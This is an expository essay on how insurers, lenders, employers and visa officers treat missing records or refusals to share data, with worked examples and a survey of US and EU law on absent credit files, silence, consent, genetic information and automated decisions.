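Favourable evidence from elsewhere may not make up for a person's missing record if the decision-maker is unsure whether that evidence is genuine. *With a Grain of Salt* (Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman, 2023) models a company whose manager may be hiding bad results while investors read outside news that may be false. Investors trust good news less when the manager is silent, because a manager who could confirm it probably would have. Better news can even lower the share price, because investors find it harder to believe.

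An employer who searches for applicants' online accounts has a similar problem, because the search may find a stranger with the same name. Suppose half of 800 applicants are reliable. Nine in ten applicants have proof of how reliable they are, and only the reliable ones show it. That leaves 440 silent applicants, 40 reliable and 400 unreliable. The employer's software finds the right person half the time. Otherwise it finds a stranger, who is equally likely to look reliable or unreliable.

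| What the software finds about a silent applicant | Number of results | About the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Looks reliable | 130 | 20 (15%) |
| Looks unreliable | 310 | 200 (65%) |

The software is equally accurate for everyone, but the employer is right to trust its bad results far more than its good ones. A reliable applicant without proof gets little benefit even when the software finds the right account.

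### When the best people stop disclosing

Outside information can also change who stays silent. *Inside and outside information* (Quigley and Walther, 2017) models banks that can pay to prove their financial health before investors see the results of a regulator's test. If the test is accurate enough, the strongest banks stay silent because they expect it to reveal their strength anyway. Investors then know that some silent banks are excellent, so they judge silence less harshly, and other good banks stop disclosing too. Quigley and Walther call this "reverse unraveling" and found that a small improvement in outside information could cause a sudden, large drop in disclosure.

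A careful driver might make the same calculation. Suppose a tracking app would cost her $50 worth of trouble and save her $400 if the insurer had not already recognised her as careful. If the insurer has a 90% chance of working that out from other data, the app would save her only $40 on average, so she doesn't install it. When careful drivers like her opt out, the insurer has less reason to be suspicious of others who do.

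This mechanism works only if disclosure is a burden and people must decide whether to disclose before they know what the outside information will show. If an insurer first quotes a price and then offers the app to anyone who wants a lower price, the careful drivers it has misjudged will have a strong reason to accept.

### Is anything of value lost?

Some critics of privacy would welcome inference that defeats it. In *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978), Posner argued that people often want privacy so that they can hide discreditable facts and mislead others. He said that sellers should not be free to hide defects in their goods, and that people also "sell" themselves to employers, lenders and future spouses. By this reasoning, a lender that infers a hidden default has only protected itself from a bad deal.

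But Posner also gives innocent reasons for secrecy. People with unexpectedly high incomes may hide them from thieves, kidnappers and relatives who want money. A lender that took their silence as bad news would be mistaken. Cofone and Robertson (2019), in *Nothing to Hide, but Something to Lose*, built a mathematical model in which some people value privacy for its own sake. They found that the standard argument that only people with something to hide will value privacy fails under this assumption.

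Posner would also protect private conversations. If outsiders could listen, people would speak more carefully and the listeners would learn little. He saw the same problem with a US law that lets students read their letters of recommendation. Most students waive the right because they know a letter they can read is worth little to its recipient.

Jann and Schottmüller (2020), in *An Informational Theory of Privacy*, apply similar reasoning to inference. In their example, Alice wants to write online that drugs should be legal, but she is looking for a job. Employers want to avoid drug users, who are more likely than other people to support legalisation. If employers can see what she writes, Alice may keep quiet even if she has never used drugs.

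Suppose 40 of 100 job-seekers would write such a post, and that 10 of those 40 use drugs, as do 3 of the other 60. (The numbers are invented.) An employer who secretly read the posts and rejected everyone who had written one would avoid 10 of the 13 drug users. Once job-seekers find out, 28 of the 40 keep quiet, and the public debate loses their views. Those 28 include 8 of the drug users, who have the most to fear. The employer now avoids only 2 drug users and also rejects 10 people who don't use drugs.

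Jann and Schottmüller call this a chilling effect. In their model, if enough people take part, employers gain nothing from watching and job-seekers as a group are worse off. Privacy doesn't help every job-seeker, though, because those who oppose legalisation lose the advantage of looking safer than its supporters. Some changes in behaviour might also be welcome. People might study more if lenders rewarded education, but penalising a taste for rap music might only make people hide what they listen to.

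There is some evidence of chilling effects outside the model. The committee that sets US interest rates has had to publish records of its discussions since 1993, and Jann and Schottmüller cite research finding that its members disagreed with the chairman less after the change. One member, Thomas Hoenig, said that "the tape has had some chilling effect on our discussions". The effect on the general public may be smaller. *Privacy online* describes a study of 41 countries in which searches for terms that people thought could get them into trouble fell by 4% after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance.

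In *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2007) objects to treating privacy as secrecy. He considers the strongest case for government data mining, in which computers scan mostly harmless facts, few officials see them, and the search might prevent a terrorist attack. He replies that combining harmless facts can reveal something a person would rather hide, that an agency may reuse data for an unrelated purpose, and that people can't correct a file they can't see. These harms can affect people who have done nothing wrong.

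Solove's reply is a good answer to the claim that nothing of value is lost. But it doesn't show that withholding a record prevents the loss, because an agency can still combine other facts about the person who withheld it.

### Why few people refuse alone

In Quigley and Walther's model, when strong banks stay silent, investors can't tell them from weak ones, which protects the weak banks from a run. The published version, *Inside and Outside Information* (2024), recommends that regulators design tests that encourage this silence.

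Careful drivers who refuse tracking can protect other people in the same way. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 careful customers who cost it $700 a year each and 1,000 careless ones who cost $1,200. It charges drivers who share their data what they each cost, and charges drivers who refuse the average cost of their group. The careless drivers all refuse. Each careful driver values privacy at $300 a year.

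| What the other careful drivers do | Price for refusing | Extra cost to a careful driver who refuses | The careful driver's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | about $1,200 | about $500 | share |
| Refuse | $950 | $250 | refuse |

The same people, with the same desire for privacy, could all end up keeping it or all giving it up. Everyone is better off if they all refuse to share their data. Careful drivers then pay $250 extra for privacy they value at $300, and careless drivers pay $250 less than they otherwise would. But if everyone else shares, the first careful driver to refuse pays about $500 extra, and each of the 1,000 careless drivers saves about 50 cents. Refusal is therefore a collective good, meaning that it benefits the whole group but few people have a reason to provide it alone.

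Careless drivers gain the most in this example, so the objection that careful people should not have to subsidise them still applies. However, when silence is common, it also protects people who have nothing to show. In Dye's model, people who would refuse whatever their record showed count towards q. If their refusals raise q from 2% to 10%, the penalty in the lender's example falls from 15 points to 9 for everyone who shows no record, including a recent immigrant who has none.

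Strong inference weakens this protection. If the insurer could tell careful refusers from careless ones, it would charge each group what it cost to insure, and the number of careful drivers who refused would no longer affect what refusers paid.

Organising people to refuse together is also hard. Peppet expects attempts to limit disclosure to set consumers against one another, because people with good records want to benefit from them. Jann and Schottmüller suggest that privacy may have to be compulsory, because it unravelled in their model when people could choose whether to be observed.

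### What withholding still protects

Even an accurate guess is often less dangerous than the record itself. In one study, friends' Twitter data placed half of the people within 69 km of where they lived, which is close enough for some advertisers but not for a stalker. Solove recalls that the man who killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer got her address from a motor vehicle department's records. Similarly, a model may infer that someone is rich, but a thief still needs the account number. Withholding a record from one company doesn't remove other copies, but it leaves one fewer that can leak.

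Withholding data can also spare people the feeling of being watched. *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2010) separates this harm from the harm people suffer when someone uses information against them in a way they did not expect or could not refuse. A driver without a tracking app may make every journey without feeling watched, even if the insurer has correctly guessed how they drive.

An inference is also easier to dispute than a verified record, which helps both people with something to hide and people the model has misjudged. If software attributes a stranger's posts to a visa applicant, the applicant can deny having written them, but only if the officer reveals what the software found. Otherwise, the applicant may not know there is anything to dispute.

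Sharing a record is sometimes the better way to correct a mistake. Peppet cites an estimate that a quarter of US credit reports contain serious errors, and a borrower with verified bank records could use them to challenge a false report. Withholding records can also lead employers to rely more on group stereotypes, as Strahilevitz argues in *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination* and the ban-the-box experiment suggested. In that case, privacy protection can backfire because employers' inferences are too crude rather than too accurate.

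### When the argument holds

Privacy protection is both harmful and useless to a person only if the decision-maker already knows what their record would show and still penalises them for withholding it. Unraveling can't cause that penalty, because a decision-maker with nothing left to learn has no reason to draw a conclusion from silence.

One possible cause is that the decision-maker treats refusal itself as misconduct. Under the State Department's June 2025 cable, an officer could find an applicant's harmless posts through a friend's public page and still count the applicant's private account as a sign of evasiveness. In the hiring experiment, participants rejected the candidate who would not reveal a grade, even though they thought that candidate had the better grade.

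Another cause is a fixed rule that ignores other evidence. If an insurer adds the same surcharge for every driver who refuses tracking, a driver it already knows is careful will pay it too. A rival with the same information could offer that driver a lower price, so competition may remove the surcharge. But visa applicants can't switch to a competitor.

The argument also holds only if the person wants privacy just to hide that one fact from that one decision-maker. It doesn't apply to someone who locks their accounts mainly to avoid a violent former partner, even if a visa officer can guess everything in those accounts.

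Where all these conditions hold, the decision-maker could drop the penalty without losing any information, because it already knows what the record would show.

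## Laws on missing records and on refusing to share

A decision-maker that profits from an opt-out penalty has little reason to drop it, so people without records often depend on the law. Some laws tell decision-makers how to treat a missing record. Others forbid penalties for refusing to share one, limit the data decision-makers may use, or require them to explain their decisions.

### The US insurance rule on absent credit records

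Many US car and home insurers use credit history to help set prices. In 2002 the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers, wrote a model law on this practice, which states could adopt or adapt. According to a sponsored column in Insurance Journal (2015), 30 states had adopted it in full and another 17 had some version of it. NCOIL readopted the model on 15 November 2025.

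Under NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2002), an insurer may not consider "an absence of credit information", or its inability to calculate a score, unless it does one of the following:

- treats the customer as if they had neutral credit information, "as defined by the insurer";
- leaves credit out and uses only its other criteria;
- treats the customer in some other way that the state's insurance regulator has approved, after presenting information that the absence relates to risk.

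The rule applies whatever the reason for the gap, so it covers people who have never borrowed as well as people whose files are too old to score. It has no exception for suspected fraud. But it applies only to personal policies, such as car and home insurance, and only to credit records, so it doesn't protect a driver who refuses a tracking app.

The option of regulator approval can undo the other two. An insurer can ask to charge people without credit records more if it has figures showing that they cost more to insure, and it has little reason to add a surcharge otherwise. The exception is therefore available exactly when a penalty would be profitable, and the model act sets no limit on the size of the surcharge.

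Neutral treatment is also weaker than it sounds, because the insurer decides what it means. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers with credit scores. It charges 50 of them $800, 30 of them $1,000 and the other 20 $1,300, which is its list price before any discount for good credit. Customers without a score cost the same on average as everyone else. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the insurer calls neutral | Price without a score | Penalty |
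|---|---|---|
| The average price for customers with scores | $960 | none |
| The price for the middle credit band | $1,000 | $40 |
| The list price, with no credit discount | $1,300 | $340 |

The last definition groups people who have no credit record with those who have the worst ones. The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group based in Texas, pointed out this weakness in its *Review of NCOIL Insurance Scoring Model* (2009). It argued that leaving credit out can have the same result, because a customer outside the credit system may miss the discounts. A legislature could fix this by borrowing the definition in Protected User Consent, which gives a person with a missing value the average for everyone with the same base features.

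The group's other main complaint was about enforcement. Insurers must file their scoring models with the state, but the filings are trade secrets, and regulators have no independent data to check an insurer's claim that people with thin files are riskier. The group, which opposes credit scoring, said in 2009 that in most states no regulator had ever challenged or rejected a credit-scoring model. The model act still keeps the filings secret and lets insurers define "neutral".

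### Stricter states

NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025), a chart by the national association of state insurance regulators, summarises the law in every state. Its summaries for Oregon and Washington state without qualification that insurers may not consider an absence of credit history, but the laws themselves are less strict. Oregon's *ORS 746.661* allows the same three treatments as the model act, and protects only consumers who have given the insurer accurate and complete information.

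Washington lets insurers charge customers more when their records are missing, but it requires better proof. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 48.19.035*, an insurer must first file actuarial data "segmented by demographic factors". These factors include age, sex and the area where the customer lives, according to the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *WSR 02-19-013* (2002). The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 284-24A-055* (2002) also requires the insurer to supply its loss history, analyse whether it has enough data to be credible, and get the commissioner's approval before using the prices.

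Segmenting by age matters because people without credit records are often young. Suppose drivers under 25 cost an insurer $1,500 a year and older drivers cost $1,000, whether or not they have a credit record. If 60% of drivers without a record and 10% of drivers with one are under 25, the first group costs $1,300 on average and the second costs $1,050. The insurer could present the $250 gap as proof that a missing record relates to risk, even though it already charges young drivers more for their age. Among drivers of the same age, there is no gap. Washington's test would still allow a surcharge if people without records cost more than others of the same age, sex and area.

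The Maryland General Assembly's *Article* on insurance goes further by barring home insurers from using credit history at all. Car insurers may use it to price a new policy, with a discount or surcharge of up to 40%, but may not use "the absence of credit history" as a factor. The law counts giving or removing a discount as a way of setting the price, so an insurer can't avoid the ban by presenting a higher price as a lost discount. It doesn't specify what price a person with no credit history should pay.

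Maryland also helps people whose records exist but were not matched by the insurer. When a search finds no credit history, *Private Passenger Motor Vehicle Insurance*, in the Code of Maryland Regulations, requires the insurer to tell the applicant and check that it has the right name, which takes little effort.

NAIC lists Massachusetts, Hawaii and Michigan among the few states that forbid car insurers to base rates on credit scores, which removes the penalty for a missing credit record. Credit freezes rarely leave insurers without a record, because many states exempt insurance from them.

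### What the protection costs

Opponents of these laws argue that careful customers end up paying for them. In Georgia, the incoming insurance commissioner, Keisha Waites, wants to ban the use of credit scores and ZIP codes. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, replied in *Incoming insurance commissioner endorses premium-raising reforms* (2026) that a ban would raise premiums for most people, especially the elderly. It quoted an insurance agency's warning that without credit scoring, premiums at some companies could rise by as much as 60%.

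Washington State banned credit-based insurance pricing in 2021, but a court overturned the ban the next year. *Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found that under the ban, homeowners with low credit scores paid about $175 less a year and those with high scores paid about $100 more. This removed roughly 70% of the price difference between them. The paper found no effect on how much cover people bought or on whether they fell behind on their mortgages.

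So careful borrowers did pay more, as the critics predicted, but far less than 60% more. Even on a $1,000 policy, an extra $100 is 10%. PIA Western Alliance's *Washington Commissioner Wants Credit Scoring Studied* (2025) quotes an industry lawyer as saying that premiums "shot up" while the ban was in force. The alliance is an insurance agents' association that had organised the lawsuit against the ban. Insurance prices were rising across much of the country at the time, so the lawyer's statement doesn't show what the ban caused.

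None of this evidence is about people without credit records. Everyone in the homeowners' data had a mortgage, and the study compares low scores with high ones. Protecting only people without a score should cost much less than banning scores altogether, because they made up only 12.5% of US adults in 2020. Suppose the same share of an insurer's customers have no score and cost $1,100 each, while the average across all customers is $1,000. If the insurer charges everyone $1,000, customers with scores pay about $14 more than they cost.

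Neutral treatment would cost more for records that people can hide, such as driving data. In the earlier example of 100 drivers, it added $50 to every policy, and more of the careless drivers might have refused to share their data once they knew there was no penalty for refusing.

### Telephone listings and absent credit files in lending

US lending law has no general rule like the insurers' model act. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and marital status. Regulation B, which implements the act, contains one narrow rule about missing records. A lender may not consider whether a telephone listing exists in the applicant's name, though it may consider whether the applicant's home has a telephone.

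The distinction makes sense as a protection for married women, whose household phone was often listed under the husband's name, so a missing listing reflected marriage customs more than likelihood of repayment. Regulation B treats credit files similarly. If an applicant asks, the lender must consider an available account in a spouse's or former spouse's name that accurately reflects the applicant's creditworthiness. It must also consider evidence from the applicant that the credit history it uses is misleading.

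These rules help people whose good record is filed under someone else's name. They do little for a person who has always paid in cash. A lender may refuse someone for having no credit history, as long as it applies the same standard to everyone and the standard does not unlawfully discriminate. Borrowers can sue and federal regulators can take action, but they must show that the lender discriminated, not just that it relied on a blank file.

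The act may help people who freeze their credit more. It bars lenders from discriminating against applicants for using, in good faith, a right under federal consumer credit law, which includes the right to a freeze. A borrower could argue that a lender must not treat a freeze as a sign of bad character. The lender has a good defense if it denies credit only because it needs the file and the borrower won't lift the freeze.

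### Silence in criminal trials

Criminal law has the best-known rule against treating silence as unfavorable evidence. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not invite a jury to treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt. An EU directive of 2016 likewise bars courts from using a suspect's silence against them. English law, by contrast, has since 1994 let courts draw adverse inferences from silence in some circumstances, though they may not convict on silence alone.

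Daniel Seidmann and Alex Stein (2000) argue in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* that the right protects innocent people even when they speak. This answers the objection that it mainly protects the guilty, since innocent people usually want to explain themselves. If silence counts as evidence of guilt, guilty suspects will make up a story, and juries that hear more false stories have less reason to believe true ones. If silence is safe, some guilty suspects will choose it, because a lie that the police can disprove is worse for them than saying nothing.

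Suppose the police question 40 innocent suspects, who all tell the truth, and 60 guilty ones. The police can disprove half of all lies. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Silence counts as guilt | Silence is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects who lie | 60 | 20 |
| Lies the police can't disprove | 30 | 10 |
| True stories from innocent suspects | 40 | 40 |
| Chance that a story nobody has disproved is true | 57% | 80% |

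An innocent suspect with no alibi witness is much more believable in the second column. The argument depends on guilty suspects responding to the rule this way, and some evidence from England suggests they do. A Home Office study by Bucke, Street and Brown (2000) found that after the law changed, the share of suspects who refused to answer any questions fell from 10% to 6%, but the share who confessed stayed at about 55%. Some of the suspects who began answering questions probably gave false accounts.

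The argument does not apply to credit files or driving logs. A careless driver can't pass for a careful one by sharing a genuine log, so protecting drivers who refuse would not make other drivers' logs more believable. The argument applies much better to social media, because people can edit what they show. If visa officers could not count a private account against anyone, some applicants with damaging posts would keep their accounts private instead of deleting the posts, so a clean public account would be better evidence of honesty.

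The legal right to silence is narrow, however. US courts may draw adverse inferences from silence in civil cases, and the right does not bind lenders, employers or visa officers.

### Consent "without detriment" in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a general rule against punishing refusal. If a company relies on a person's consent to use their data, the person must have given it freely. According to the regulation's preamble, consent is not free if the person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". National regulators can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

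The main dispute is over websites that charge people for refusing. In 2023 Meta began offering European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between accepting personalised advertising and paying a monthly fee. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on such "pay or consent" schemes in April 2024. Folks explains in *Pay, OK or a third way* that the board found large platforms' practices fell short of the GDPR's principles. PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog* summarises two of the board's conditions: the fee must not be so high that it pushes people into consenting, and people who refuse should not suffer harms such as exclusion from the service.

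The opinion does not ban fees or name a price at which a fee becomes coercive. The Digital Markets Act, a separate law for the largest platforms, has had a more immediate effect. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under that act over its pay-or-consent scheme, and Meta later agreed to offer a version of its services that uses less personal data for advertising. Digital Watch's *Public consultation* reports that the Commission and the board then published draft guidelines on how the two laws apply together, in which they also question "pay or accept" models.

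Lenders and insurers can often avoid the "without detriment" test, because consent is only one of the legal grounds for using data. A lender may argue that it needs the data to enter into a contract or to meet its duty to check that a borrower can repay. The preamble also recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, which does not require consent. The test does not protect people who never had a record, because they have not refused anything.

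Unraveling is a harder problem because it can leave people who refuse to share their data worse off even when nobody has decided to punish them. The GDPR has no fixed rule for deciding whether that counts as a detriment.

The question will become more pressing if the EU passes its draft law on financial data access, which the Commission proposed in June 2023. The law would extend data sharing beyond bank accounts to other products, including mortgages, savings, investments and car and home insurance. Customers would choose whether to share. Under the Commission's text, EU banking and insurance regulators would write guidelines on using personal data in consumer credit scores and life and health insurance pricing. These guidelines could limit how much people must reveal if they share, but would not by themselves cap the price for people who don't.

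### Retaliation and automated decisions in California

Under California's privacy law, a business may not refuse to serve people, charge them different prices, or give them worse quality because they used their privacy rights. An employer may not retaliate against a worker or job applicant for using those rights. The law allows price differences "reasonably related" to the value of the data, but only if the business can estimate that value in good faith, and its incentives may not be coercive. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce these rules, and individuals generally can't sue over them.

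A model that penalises thin files may still be lawful, because the rule applies when a business treats people worse *because* they used a right. Suppose a fraud model gives low scores to everyone who appears in few databases. It treats a recent immigrant the same way as a person who has deleted their data, so the business, which may not even know who deleted data, can say that it punished nobody for doing so. The rule may also not protect people who clear their records through the Delete Act, as that act is in a separate part of the state's code.

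The law also largely exempts information that federal law on credit reports or financial privacy already covers, so it mostly doesn't apply to a lender's use of an ordinary credit file.

California's new regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main requirements. The regulations cover decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, but not insurance. They apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Businesses must tell people before using such a system on them, explain the result if asked, and often let them opt out. They don't have to offer an opt-out if they let people appeal to a human with the power to change the decision. In their explanations, they may leave out details that would help fraudsters.

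Under the regulations, a person can refuse to let software evaluate them, and the business may not retaliate. But the regulations do not specify how the human reviewer should treat a blank field. A reviewer who distrusts files with little data could reach the same result as the software.

### Genetic tests

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 deals with unraveling more effectively than most privacy laws. Health insurers may not use genetic information to decide whom to cover or how much to charge, and they generally may not ask people to take a genetic test. The law's definition of genetic information includes family medical history as well as test results.

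The ban on use matters most because a law that only stopped insurers from asking would still let people volunteer good results, just as ban-the-box laws let applicants volunteer a clean record. Under this act a good result can't lower the price, so nobody gains by showing one, and insurers can't act on anything they infer from a missing result. The law protects people who never took a test, hid their result, or disclosed a bad one.

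The act also covers employers with at least 15 workers, but with more exceptions. One exception lets employers collect genetic information through voluntary wellness programmes, which has led to disputes over what "voluntary" means. Yale University charged some employees $25 a week ($1,300 a year) if they opted out of its programme. Employees sued in 2019 under this act and a disability law. Yale settled in 2022 for about $1.3 million and suspended the fee for four years, so the court never decided whether the charge was legal.

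The act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurers. Florida has barred those insurers from using genetic test results since 2020. Most states have no comparable ban, so a life insurer there may be able to ask for results and draw conclusions from a refusal. The agenda for a July 2025 meeting of NCOIL (2025) included a model law on life insurers' use of genetic information.

Extending the ban to life insurance would cost more than extending it to people with no credit record. A person who learns that they are likely to die young can buy a very large policy without telling the insurer what they know, but few people base the amount of car insurance they buy on their credit file.

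### Limits on what lenders may look at

A decision-maker can't penalise someone for lacking a record that it isn't allowed to look for. The EU's new consumer credit directive requires lenders to assess borrowers using relevant and accurate information about their income, spending and other financial circumstances, and bars them from treating social networks as an outside source of that information. Member states had to apply the rules from 20 November 2026.

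This protects people who have no accounts, people who keep theirs private and people whose friends post about them. It doesn't apply to mortgages, which have their own directive, or to employers and landlords. Lenders may still consult credit databases, and the directive doesn't require them to treat an empty entry as neutral. If software assesses an application, the borrower can ask for human involvement, an explanation and a review. National authorities enforce the directive, so its effect will depend on how each country has written it into law.

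The EU's AI Act permits credit scoring but classes it as high-risk. Companies that build such systems must examine their training data for bias and for gaps that could prevent compliance, and must design the systems so that people can oversee them. A lender could meet these duties and still charge more for a missing record if it had documented and tested the practice. The act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

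Since February 2025, the act has also banned some social scoring. The ban covers systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. It applies to companies as well as governments, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A landlord's system that marked tenants down for avoiding social media might fall under the ban. An ordinary credit score based on relevant financial data probably would not, even if it gave low scores to people with little credit history.

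### The right to a reason

Other laws allow the penalty but require the decision-maker to disclose it. A US lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and it may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The sample form in Regulation B lists "no credit file" and "limited credit experience" as possible reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a company to give notice when it takes adverse action because of a credit report, and federal guidance has long treated a refusal based on a missing file as such an action.

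These notices reach people who have never had a record, but "no credit file" does not explain why the file is missing or help them get one quickly.

Insurers may tell customers even less. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that an insurer owes an applicant for a first policy a notice only if they would have paid less had the insurer ignored their credit report. GEICO, one of the insurers in the case, compared each applicant's price with the price a neutral score would have produced. A customer treated as neutral therefore gets no notice, even if good credit would have saved them hundreds of dollars. The Center for Economic Justice wanted insurers to notify everyone who doesn't get the best price, and to show them their value for each important factor beside the ideal value.

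European courts have given people a stronger right to an explanation. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that scores borrowers for banks. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision and that it had only supplied a number. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked, and the scoring company could say it hadn't decided anything.

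In February 2025, the court explained what people are entitled to learn. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer had a right to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually used. Giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the result could help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

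That kind of explanation suits missing records well. A person refused for a thin file could learn that the same application would have succeeded with two years of rent payments, which gives them something to work on. Or they could learn that nothing they could add would have mattered, which is evidence that the lender is penalising missing data itself. The right may change, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would loosen the conditions for using automated decisions in contracts. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor issued a joint opinion on the package in February 2026.

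### Fraud checks and people who never had a record

Most of these laws protect either people who refuse to share a record or people who never had one. Many also allow fraud checks, where having few records causes some of the worst problems.

| Rule | Does it protect someone who never had a record? | Room for fraud checks |
|---|---|---|
| US insurance model act | Yes, for credit records | No exception in the rule on absent credit |
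| GDPR consent | No | Companies can rely on grounds other than consent |
| California's non-retaliation rule | No | Businesses may keep data they need for security |
| US genetic law | Yes | No general exception |
| EU consumer credit directive | Yes, for social networks | Lenders may still check other sources |
| AI Act on credit scoring | Only through general duties on data and oversight | Fraud detection is not in the high-risk class |
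| US notices of refusal | Yes, but only by giving a reason | A lender can cite an address it couldn't verify |

The AI Act's exception is the widest of these. A bank that uses one model to predict repayment and another to detect financial fraud must meet the high-risk duties only for the repayment model. Yet the fraud model can do more harm to an honest newcomer, because a false alarm can lead to an outright refusal.

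Companies have good reasons to keep some details of fraud checks secret, since a criminal who knows that a six-month-old phone number causes suspicion will buy the number earlier. But they can keep those details secret and still tell people the outcome. Under the GDPR, a person refused by an automated fraud check can still have a right to human review. Under the Austrian ruling, a court or regulator can examine the model on the person's behalf, testing the company's reasons without making them public.
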